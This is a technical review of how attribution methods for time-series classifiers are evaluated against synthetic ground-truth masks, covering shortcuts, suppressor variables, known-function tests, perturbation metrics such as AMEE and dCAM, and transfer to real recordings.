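Shortcuts break the argument at step 1, and the example code in Baer's paper contains one. Class 0 has a pulse of height 3 and class 1 has a sine wave of height 3, each in a window of 30 steps out of 100. The code then rescales every series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pulse has the same shape as in the datasets of Baer and colleagues, the 70 cells outside the window have a mean of about −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.78 in class 0, compared with 0 and 0.65 in class 1. The average of these 70 cells in a series therefore separates the classes almost without error. The patterns inside the window are just as easy to tell apart, so we cannot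 tell from accuracy whether a network uses the patterns or the background.

### A useful channel without class information

A cell can also help a network when it contains no information about the class at all. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose channel 1 records a planted signal s, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, together with a disturbance d and a little sensor noise e. Channel 2 records only the disturbance:

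x₁ = s + d + e

x₂ = d

In a brain recording, channel 2 could be an electrode near the eyes that picks up nothing but blinks. Let d have a standard deviation of 2 and e a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier computes x₁ − x₂ = s + e, which removes the disturbance:

| Channels used | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 69% |
| Channel 2 | 50% |
| Both | 98% |

The mask marks only channel 1, where the generator put the signal. But the classifier gives the two channels weights of 1 and −1, so it relies on both.

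In a positive-class sample without sensor noise where d is 3, the channels hold 4 and 3, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives them scores of 4 and −3. In a second such sample where d is −3, the channels hold −2 and −3, and the scores are −2 and 3. Keeping only the positive scores, as Turbé and colleagues do, gives a perfect match with the mask in the first sample and a complete miss in the second, even though the classifier did the same calculation in both and Integrated Gradients described it correctly each time.

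The suppressor can even have the larger weight. If channel 2 picked up the disturbance at only 40% of its strength in channel 1, the classifier would have to multiply x₂ by 2.5 to cancel it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) likewise found cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative variable. The group's earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022), reports that most of the attribution methods it tested could not distinguish important variables from suppressors.

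Both papers treat a high score for a suppressor as a mistake. They build on *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014), which had a different purpose from explaining a network. Its example is a surgeon who needs to know where a process originates to decide where to remove brain tissue, so a map that pointed to the blink electrode would be dangerous.

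An engineer who maintains the classifier, by contrast, needs the map to show the blink electrode. If that electrode fails and returns zeros, accuracy drops from 98% to 69%, and a map that gives it no weight hides this risk. A map meant to show what a network relies on should therefore include the suppressor.

Some methods, such as PATTERN, do give channel 2 exactly zero. PATTERN multiplies a linear classifier's weights by the covariance of the data, which measures how strongly each channel varies with the output. In the example, the output s + e has a covariance of 1.25 with channel 1 and 0 with channel 2. PATTERN would therefore match the mask perfectly, but only because it measures what the surgeon wants to know.

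Perturbation metrics support the engineer's view, since overwriting channel 2 makes the predictions worse. This is why Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also reject faithfulness scores as a substitute for correctness. A suppressor is therefore one possible cause when a mask-based score and a perturbation metric disagree.

The benchmarks also contain suppressors, mostly at other time steps rather than in other channels. Examples are the last cell before a Maryland block with an autoregressive background, and the slow wave on either side of a burst in the frequency-sum data. These values are part of the calculation, although they look like harmless context and the mask marks them as 0.

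### Objections to comparing with a mask

Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised several of these problems for graph neural networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their argument, which includes three pitfalls besides partial use:

- A network may not use one class's pattern at all, because the constants that it adds to its outputs (bias terms) can make that class the default answer. No attribution method can then find the pattern by examining the network.
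- A trivial rule, such as marking the nearest neighbours of a node, may match the mask without any connection to the network.
- If the network performs poorly or its design forces it to process irrelevant parts of the graph, a low score may be the network's fault.

The default answer is probably a problem for time series too, for example if a network detects only the stronger of the two sine waves in Baer and colleagues' data.

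Faber and colleagues still used ground truth, despite the title of their paper. They proposed three synthetic datasets designed to avoid these pitfalls and used them to test gradient methods and two methods made for graphs. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), the networks' accuracy ranged from 81% to 100%, so the third pitfall may still apply to the least accurate networks.

Other results on graphs are more favourable to masks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations based on Counterfactual and Factual Reasoning* (2022) scored explanations by whether the marked part is sufficient for the prediction and whether it is necessary. On three datasets with known patterns, these scores correlated strongly with how well the explanations matched the mask. Baer and colleagues found correlations close to zero in their time series experiment, so a strong correlation on one kind of data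 may not hold on another.

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose AXE, a method that evaluates explanations without masks. It measures how accurately the network's predictions can be recovered from the inputs that an explanation ranks highest. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue that masks are inadequate because every model is compared with the same ideal explanation. This hides differences between the models in a Rashomon set, which perform equally well but may work differently. They report that AXE detected "fairwashing", in which someone manipulates explanations to make an unfair model look fair, in 100% of cases.

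The criticism of masks is sound, but a cell can predict a network's output without the network using it. Suppose a network averages nine cells of the Maryland block, and a faulty map marks nine other cells of the same block. Either set determines the class 99.9% of the time, so the wrong cells predict the network's answers almost perfectly. By its description, AXE would give the faulty map a nearly perfect score. In the suppressor example, channel 2 alone doesn't help predict the classifier's answers, although the classifier depends on it. AXE is therefore most convincing when the inputs are not redundant, but planted patterns in time series usually are redundant.

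Baer responds to Rawal and colleagues that mask-based tests can still serve as a sanity check, which every sound method should pass. Failing would then count against a method, even if passing proves little. But a sound method can fail a mask-based test if the network uses something other than the planted feature, so Baer's reply holds only if someone has checked that the network relies on that feature.

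### Replacing the network with a known function

The most direct solution is to remove the trained network. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, wrote a function themselves and asked attribution methods to explain it. Each input has 50 channels and 50 time steps of autoregressive noise, and the function returns one number per step:

f(X)ₜ = Σᵢ xₜᵢ² if step t is in a chosen set of steps, and 0 otherwise

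The function sums over a chosen set of channels. In the "rare feature" test, it uses five random channels during about half of the time steps. In the "rare time" test, it uses about half of the channels during five consecutive steps. Either way, it uses about 5% of the cells, and the researchers know which ones. The function has no classes to predict and isn't trained, so it can't learn a shortcut.

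They used the test to introduce Dynamask, which gives every cell a score between 0 and 1. A cell with a score of 1 keeps its value, and a lower score blends the cell with its neighbours in time. Dynamask adjusts the scores so that the output stays the same while only a fixed share of cells keeps high scores. It repeats this for different shares and selects the result that best reproduces the output.

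These are the averages over ten repetitions, scored with the areas under precision (AUP) and recall (AUR) that the TimeX tests also used:

| Method | Rare channels: AUP | Rare channels: AUR | Rare time steps: AUP | Rare time steps: AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Feature permutation | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
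| Shapley Value Sampling | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask identifies far more of the important cells. The table does not support this, because AUR is the average score inside the mask after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1. With a baseline of zero, the exact contribution of a cell to this function is its squared value, which Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley Value Sampling all return. A few of the roughly 130 squared values are much larger than the rest, so rescaling makes most of the scores small. By a rough calculation, a map of the exact contributions would have an AUR of about 0.13, which is what the older methods got.

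Dynamask has a higher AUR because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. This may make maps easier to read, but it does not make them more correct. A cell with a value of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output and a cell with a value of 2 adds 4, so there is good reason to score them differently.

Dynamask also benefited from its search range. The range covered shares from 0.1% to 5% of all cells, and the true share is about 5%. Someone explaining a real network would not know where to set the upper limit.

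Even so, the experiment showed that all five methods almost never gave high scores to cells that the function ignores, which no test on a trained network can show. If one of these methods later marks cells outside the mask on a trained network, the network becomes a more plausible cause. But this function is much simpler than a network, since each cell contributes independently of the others. The function also can't be used with methods that need a network's internal structure, so Crabbé and van der Schaar had to leave out DeepLIFT.

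More demanding functions would be easy to write. One function could return x₁ − x₂ to test how a method treats suppressors. Another could average three cells of a 900-cell block to test whether a method also marks the other 897. A function with two bursts that matter only in combination would test the same ability as the frequency-sum data, and we would know exactly what the function uses.

### A known rule with a trained network

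Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, took a middle course by publishing the rule behind the labels but training a network to learn it. In their "state" data, a hidden system switches at random between two states and produces three channels. Every time step has its own label, which is 1 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the current value of channel 1 in the first state and of channel 2 in the second. (They number the channels from 0.) The network sees the channels but never the state.

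They built the data to test FIT, an attribution method for networks that update their prediction at every step. FIT measures how much of the latest change in the prediction a cell explains by itself:

score = KL(new prediction ‖ old prediction) − KL(new prediction ‖ prediction with only this cell added)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. FIT adds only one cell by drawing plausible values for the other channels from a second network trained to model the series. If the cell accounts for the whole change, the second term is 0 and the score is as high as possible.

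Tonekaboni and colleagues marked a cell as important only if the state had just changed and the label now depended on that channel. With this mask, FIT had the best AUROC, at 0.798, against 0.565 for Integrated Gradients. AUROC is the probability that a random cell inside the mask outranks a random cell outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that gradient methods found the right channel but kept marking it after the state change.

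Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the experiment with a mask covering a third of all cells, arguing that the label depends on exactly one channel at every step. Integrated Gradients then had an AUROC of 0.91, just behind Dynamask at 0.93, while FIT and the remaining methods had at most 0.85. The two studies trained their own networks, but the most likely reason for the reversal is that the 2021 mask counted continuing to mark the right channel as correct, while the 2020 mask counted it as an error.

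FIT's mask is suited to explaining why a prediction changed, and the later mask to explaining what determines the label now, but neither was derived from the network. To apply the rule, the network has to infer the hidden state from the channels, and the averages of channels 1 and 2 each differ by 2 between the states. If the states were equally common, either channel alone would identify the state at a single step 87% of the time, and both together 94%. A good network should therefore use both channels, including the one that both masks mark as 0.

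Accuracy is also little help in telling whether a network has learned the rule or just the hidden state. With the published settings, a classifier that used only the hidden state would predict about 79% of labels correctly. One that also used the right channel's value could reach only about 80%, because the labels are partly random.

The simpler "spike" data from the same paper have a similar ambiguity. The label switches to 1 at the first spike in one particular channel and stays at 1. The mask marks only this first spike, and gradient methods scored lower for marking later ones. After a second spike, however, either spike is enough to determine the label, and a network may well use the more recent one.

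### Checks on a trained network

Most researchers want to know what trained networks rely on, so they need evidence that does not come from the attribution methods under test. One source is an accuracy ceiling, the highest accuracy any classifier could reach using only part of the feature. On the frequency-sum data, the ceiling for one burst is 75%, so a network with 93% accuracy must use both bursts in at least some samples.

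Accuracy ceilings are useful only if the feature has little redundancy, which a designer can control. For example, the designer could lower the shift from 1 to 0.155 in the small Maryland block of 225 cells. With Gaussian noise, a classifier that uses all 225 cells would then reach 99% accuracy, one that uses half of them 95%, and one that uses a tenth of them 77%. A network with 98% accuracy would have to use at least 176 of the cells. However, the signal would be much fainter, and real networks may fail to learn it without a lot of training data.

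Swapping the planted feature tests the network more directly:

1. Generate a sample from class 0 and store its background separately.
2. Add the planted feature of class 1 to the same background, in the same place.
3. Apply the same rescaling as for the original sample, with the same mean and standard deviation.
4. Record whether the network's prediction changes to class 1.

If the prediction follows the feature in nearly every pair, the background cannot be deciding the class. The altered sample looks more natural than one with overwritten cells because it contains a complete feature. Step 3 matters because rescaling the new sample separately would bring back the class difference in the background. Running the test with and without separate rescaling would show whether the network uses that difference.

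The check should swap the feature rather than the cells that contain it. In the suppressor example, if s is replaced in channel 1 and the disturbance is left alone, the classifier's answer matches the new signal 98% of the time. Copying all of channel 1 from another sample would also bring in a disturbance that channel 2 cannot cancel. The answer would then match the new signal only 64% of the time, which could be mistaken for weak reliance on the feature.

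Swapping only part of the feature can show that the network uses only part of it. If swapping the first ten steps of a window always changes the prediction and swapping the rest never does, the mask is too large for this network. But if the parts carry redundant evidence, each may be enough on its own to keep the old prediction, so one also has to swap them together.

To check for shortcuts, one can remove the planted feature from all training and test samples and train a new network. The removal also undoes the feature's effect on the position of the window, but keeps any traces the feature left in the background. If the new network can still tell the classes apart, the data contain a shortcut. Blanking the window is not enough when its length differs between classes, because the length of the gap would reveal the class.

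A positive result does not prove that the original network used the shortcut, because a retrained network may work differently. Turbé and colleagues raised this objection to ROAR. A negative result does not rule out that the original network uses the feature. In the suppressor example, a network retrained on channel 2 alone reaches 50% accuracy, no better than chance, yet the original classifier needs that channel.

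Repeating the training with different random seeds and architectures shows how much a result depends on one particular network. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained five networks on the state data, and the variation in their AUROC scores rounded to 0.00, so the strong result for Integrated Gradients did not depend on one training run. Many of the comparisons on the frequency-sum and amplitude data did not repeat the training in this way. If a method's score varies between equally accurate networks, swapping parts of the feature can help show whether the networks use different cells or the method is unstable.

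Agreement between architectures is limited evidence, because all of them can learn the same shortcut. A better comparison uses networks that should differ in a known way. One could train network A on data with the planted feature only in channel 1 and network B on data with it only in channel 2, then show both a sample with the feature in both channels. Swapping the feature in each channel would confirm which channel each network uses. A sound attribution method should then produce different maps for A and B, while a method that only finds conspicuous patterns in the data would mark both channels for both networks.

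## What synthetic results say about models trained on real data

Most people who need an attribution map have a network trained on real recordings, so synthetic benchmarks help them only if the results carry over. Turbé and colleagues call their frequency-sum data "a good proxy for real-world classification tasks" because the six attribution methods they tested performed consistently on it and on two real datasets, the heartbeat recordings and Ford A (a public set of engine recordings).

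Their published scores can be used to check this. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' AUCS values on each pair of datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The numbers in brackets exclude KernelSHAP, which inflates the agreement because it came last for every network on every dataset.

| Network | Synthetic and Ford A | Synthetic and heartbeats | Ford A and heartbeats |
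|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.83 (0.70) | 0.83 (0.70) |
| CNN | 0.83 (0.70) | 0.83 (0.70) | 0.54 (0.20) |
| Transformer | 0.90 (0.82) | 0.99 (0.97) | 0.94 (0.90) |

The rankings clearly resemble each other, but six methods and two real datasets are a small basis for a general claim. Without KernelSHAP, three of the six synthetic-to-real correlations are 0.70, and a random order of the remaining five methods would reach at least that value 12% of the time (14 of 120 possible orders). Some differences in order are also trivial. For the CNN on Ford A, four methods score between 0.483 and 0.499, and retraining the network could easily reorder them.

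The last column shows a limit on what any proxy could achieve. On the CNN, the rankings from the two real datasets hardly agree without KernelSHAP, so no synthetic dataset could have matched both exactly. Using the right network also matters, because on the synthetic data alone, the rankings for two different networks correlate at only 0.56 to 0.70 without KernelSHAP.

The evidence supports the claim better if it is only about which method to choose. Shapley Value Sampling, which has the highest AUCS on the synthetic data, also has the highest AUCS in five of the six comparisons on real data. The exception is the CNN on heartbeats, where it comes third with 0.341, behind DeepLiftSHAP with 0.465. With F1S, the method that scores best on the synthetic data also scores best in all six real comparisons.

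However, these are all perturbation scores, and agreement between them does not show that the maps are correct. If overwriting with noise gives better scores to certain kinds of map, such as compact ones, it probably does so on both real and synthetic data. More datasets would still make the comparison of rankings more reliable. Wei and colleagues ran experiments on 20 public datasets as well as their synthetic one, and these would be a much better basis for the same calculation.

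### Ten synthetic and fifteen real datasets

A larger comparison gives a less favourable result. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) introduced AMEE, a framework that ranks attribution maps for a dataset. AMEE overwrites a growing share of each series, starting with the highest-scoring time steps, and measures how much accuracy several "referee" classifiers lose. It repeats this with four kinds of replacement value, rescales the results and averages them. The best map for a dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

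AMEE's referees can be different from the classifier that an attribution map explains. AMEE therefore measures how useful the marked time steps are to classifiers in general for predicting the class, rather than how much one network relies on them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight kinds of map on ten single-channel datasets from the Maryland generator and 15 real datasets. Some of the maps explain ROCKET, a classifier built on random convolution filters, or MrSEQL, which turns a series into strings of symbols and looks for telling sequences. These are the average scores:

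| Map | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| SHAP on ROCKET | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| LIME on ROCKET | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| SHAP on MrSEQL | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| LIME on MrSEQL | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Weights of MrSEQL | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The rank correlation between the two columns, leaving out random scores, is only 0.31. The ridge regression, a simple linear classifier, causes most of the disagreement, and without it the correlation is 0.71. The classifier learns one weight per time step and uses the same weights for every series. In these synthetic datasets, the shifted block stays in the same place, so the weights show where it is. Patterns in real data often move or stretch, which probably explains why the same map did barely better than random scores there.

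Because AMEE rescales each dataset separately, one can compare the methods' rankings across the two columns but not their scores. The random baseline came last on all ten synthetic datasets, but at least one method did worse than random on 12 of the 15 real ones.

Real datasets from the same field can also produce very different results. ECG5000 and ECG200 are both sets of heartbeats, but GradientSHAP had the top score on ECG5000 and only 0.13 on ECG200.

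For three of the real datasets, experts know roughly where the classes differ. One contains light spectra of Arabica and Robusta coffee, which differ mainly in a region that indicates chlorogenic acid content. The maps that AMEE ranked highest marked this region, while the lowest-ranked maps did not. The top maps also matched the experts' regions for hand movements with and without a gun and for correct and faulty jumps. This supports AMEE as a measure of where class information lies, although Nguyen and colleagues compared the maps with the experts' regions by eye.

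The jump data also show that such rankings can be fragile. When *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) applied AMEE to jump recordings with all channels joined end to end, the best method was close to random.

### The replacement value changes the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues included the true mask among the maps for the synthetic data. On the dataset that was hardest to classify, AMEE ranked the true mask first when it used all four kinds of replacement, but only sixth when it used just one, such as the average value at each time step. The ranking also depended on the referee. On the jump data, a ResNet referee with 92% accuracy ranked the random map above all the others.

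Šimić, Veas and Sabol studied the problem on five real datasets in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (2025). They combined 23 kinds of replacement with 12 attribution methods and five types of network, and trained five networks of each type per dataset. Their score, which builds on the degradation score, is high if the highest-ranked stretches matter much more than the lowest-ranked ones and do so in nearly every sample.

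For ResNet, the best replacement on Ford A was a straight line between the neighbouring values. On Ford B, which contains engine recordings with added noise, it was the average of the overwritten stretch. The best replacement also depended on the network. On fetal heartbeat recordings, ResNet and InceptionTime were both about 95% accurate, but the best replacement was a copy of the preceding stretch for ResNet and zero for InceptionTime.

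Šimić and colleagues conclude that the right replacement depends on what the network has learned as well as on the data. This is a problem for benchmarks that overwrite cells with fresh values from their own generator, because those values look natural but are not necessarily neutral to the network. Šimić and colleagues also criticise Turbé and colleagues for using only one kind of noise.

To address this, they rank the methods under several replacements and average the ranks, giving more weight to replacements with which the best method scores highly. A replacement that happens to inflate one method's score therefore gets extra weight. The rule that Serramazza and colleagues used to select replacements has a similar weakness.

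*Signal or noise?* (2026), a study of 12 attribution methods on 90 CNNs that classify heartbeats, shows how synthetic results can help to interpret real ones. Overwriting the 30% of the input that SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered the networks' AUROC to about 0.50, which is chance level. With DeepLiftSHAP and the plain gradient, the AUROC was still about 0.65. In a Maryland test on synthetic data, SmoothGrad also caused the fastest drop of these three methods but agreed least with the mask, so its steep drop on heartbeats is weak evidence that its maps locate the right features.

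### What real recordings add

The evidence in real recordings is often redundant, as in the heartbeat example, where one lead seemed to be enough for the network. It is also often spread out. Existing generators reproduce redundant evidence with the Maryland blocks and spread-out evidence with the whole-series sine waves, but little can then be learned from the mask about which cells a particular network uses.

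Channels in real recordings are also related to each other, sometimes exactly. In a standard ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I, and three more leads are fixed combinations of the same two. A network that uses lead III and one that subtracts lead I from lead II would give the same answer for every real patient, but their correct attribution maps would differ. Overwriting lead III alone would create a recording that no heart could produce. A generator can imitate these relationships by computing some channels from others. The suppressor data of Wilming and colleagues contain related variables, but the Maryland and frequency-sum generators fill each channel independently.

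Labels in real data can be wrong. Random errors are easy to imitate by flipping some labels, and Tonekaboni and colleagues' state data have similar randomness because chance partly determines each label. Systematic errors are a greater threat to an evaluation. If doctors miss a disease more often in noisy recordings, noise becomes evidence for the label "healthy", and a network can learn to use it.

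Confounders have a similar effect. Suppose a hospital that treats mostly sick patients has a device that adds a faint electrical hum to its recordings. A synthetic dataset could include the hum in 90% of the series in one class and 10% in the other, so a network could reach 90% accuracy from the hum alone. A good attribution method should reveal the hum if the network uses it. Since the hum runs through the whole recording, the test would need a mask over frequencies. The rescaling in Baer and colleagues' datasets accidentally introduced class differences of this kind.

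Tests that plant a shortcut in the data, such as a hum, can show whether an attribution method would reveal it, but they cover only the shortcuts that a designer thinks of.

Real applications may also use larger networks, or networks pretrained on many other datasets. Pretrained time series models often cut the input into short patches and rescale each series, so the score for one cell also reflects its patch and the average of the whole series. The Maryland and frequency-sum results come from much smaller networks trained from scratch, so they don't show how the same methods behave on a pretrained model. Fine-tuning such a model on synthetic data and scoring its maps against the mask would be a straightforward way to test this.

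### Planting patterns in real series

An intermediate design keeps real series as the background and plants a known pattern in them. *dCAM* (2022), the paper that introduced the attribution method of that name, uses series from public archives, including the changing brightness of stars. Each channel is a chain of randomly chosen series from one class, and the planted patterns come from another class. The paper has two types of dataset:

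- In Type 1, one class contains two planted patterns in random channels at random positions, and the other class contains none.
- In Type 2, both classes contain planted patterns. In one class two patterns occur at the same time, and in the other they occur at different times.

A network can solve Type 1 by examining each channel separately, but it must compare channels to solve Type 2, where a single pattern gives no information about the class.

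dCAM builds on class activation maps, which weight the responses of a CNN's last convolutional layer by their contribution to the class. An ordinary class activation map gives one score per time step, with no separate scores for channels. To score channels separately, dCAM feeds the network the same sample with its channels in 100 random orders. The response changes with a channel's position if the channel contains a planted pattern, and stays much the same if it contains nothing relevant. A channel's final score at each time step is this variation multiplied by the average response at that time step.

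These are the results for dResNet on the star data, with the maps scored by AUC-PR:

| Channels | Type 1: accuracy | Type 1: AUC-PR | Type 2: accuracy | Type 2: AUC-PR | Random AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

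On Type 1, the network stays accurate as channels are added, but its maps get worse. The patterns become harder to find because their share of the cells falls to a tenth, though even the map for 100 channels is far above chance. On Type 2, the maps fail when the network stops classifying well, so their low scores are not evidence against dCAM.

Accuracy and localization are not strictly linked, though. On the second set of background series, with 60 channels and Type 2 data, dResNet was only 61% accurate, but its maps reached an AUC-PR of 0.34. The model may have detected the patterns without learning to compare their timing.

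A simpler network, cResNet, processes each channel separately. On Type 1 star data, it was 100% accurate and its maps scored at least 0.92 for every number of channels, about twice dCAM's best score. On Type 2, its accuracy was close to 50% and its maps were no better than random. The background series came from the same source in both cases, so changing only the rule that separates the classes made the best combination of network and method one of the worst.

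A network can still learn shortcuts when the backgrounds are real. Pasting a segment into a recording can leave a jump at each end, and a network could learn to detect the jumps. Type 2 is safer in this respect because both classes contain pasted segments.

The paper also applies dCAM to real 76-channel recordings of surgeons operating a robot, and reports 100% accuracy at identifying the surgeons' experience level. The maps highlighted the angle of the grippers and two particular gestures, one of which an earlier study had also found. But there were only 39 recordings, split at random into training and test sets. If the same surgeon appeared in both, the network could have recognised the person instead of the skill. The maps alone can't show which it recognised, because a surgeon's personal habits would also appear in gestures and grip.

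People with their own recordings can use a cleaner version of this design, based on random assignment. They can take recordings from a single class, divide them at random into two groups, and plant a different pattern in each group. Device hum, personal habits and errors in the original labels are then related to the new classes only by chance. The background keeps its natural complexity, and the mask is known. All of one person's recordings should go into either the training set or the test set, so that the network isn't tested on people it was trained on. The network still has to be retrained for the new task, so the result applies to the attribution method on this type of network and background, not to the network someone originally wanted to explain.

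### Failures carry over better than successes

KernelSHAP's poor results on the frequency-sum data were a useful warning about real data, because they probably came from using too few runs for thousands of cells, and long real recordings create the same problem. On the heartbeat data, KernelSHAP scored 0.025 for the CNN, below the 0.047 for random scores. In one of Šimić and colleagues' tests, with a ResNet on Ford A and the default settings, it scored 0.005, compared with 0.009 for random scores and 0.451 for feature ablation.

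Such a failure is evidence against the method only with the settings used, and only if the network has learned the task. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, SHAP on MrSEQL ranked sixth of eight on the synthetic data but second on the real data. MrSEQL was less accurate than ROCKET on several of the synthetic datasets, so the maps may have reflected a poor classifier.

Success on a synthetic test is harder to generalize than failure, because the test may not contain whatever makes the method fail elsewhere. The ridge regression did well when the pattern stayed in one place, and cResNet's maps did well when each channel could be examined separately. Neither result held when those conditions changed. A synthetic test can therefore justify dropping KernelSHAP from a heartbeat study when it is limited to few runs, but not trusting Shapley Value Sampling's map for a particular patient.

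Choosing among the remaining methods requires tests on the actual network. One can try several replacement values and repeat the evaluation on an untrained copy of the network, which has learned nothing for an attribution map to show. When Šimić and colleagues tested an untrained ResNet on Ford A, no combination of method and replacement value scored above 0.006.
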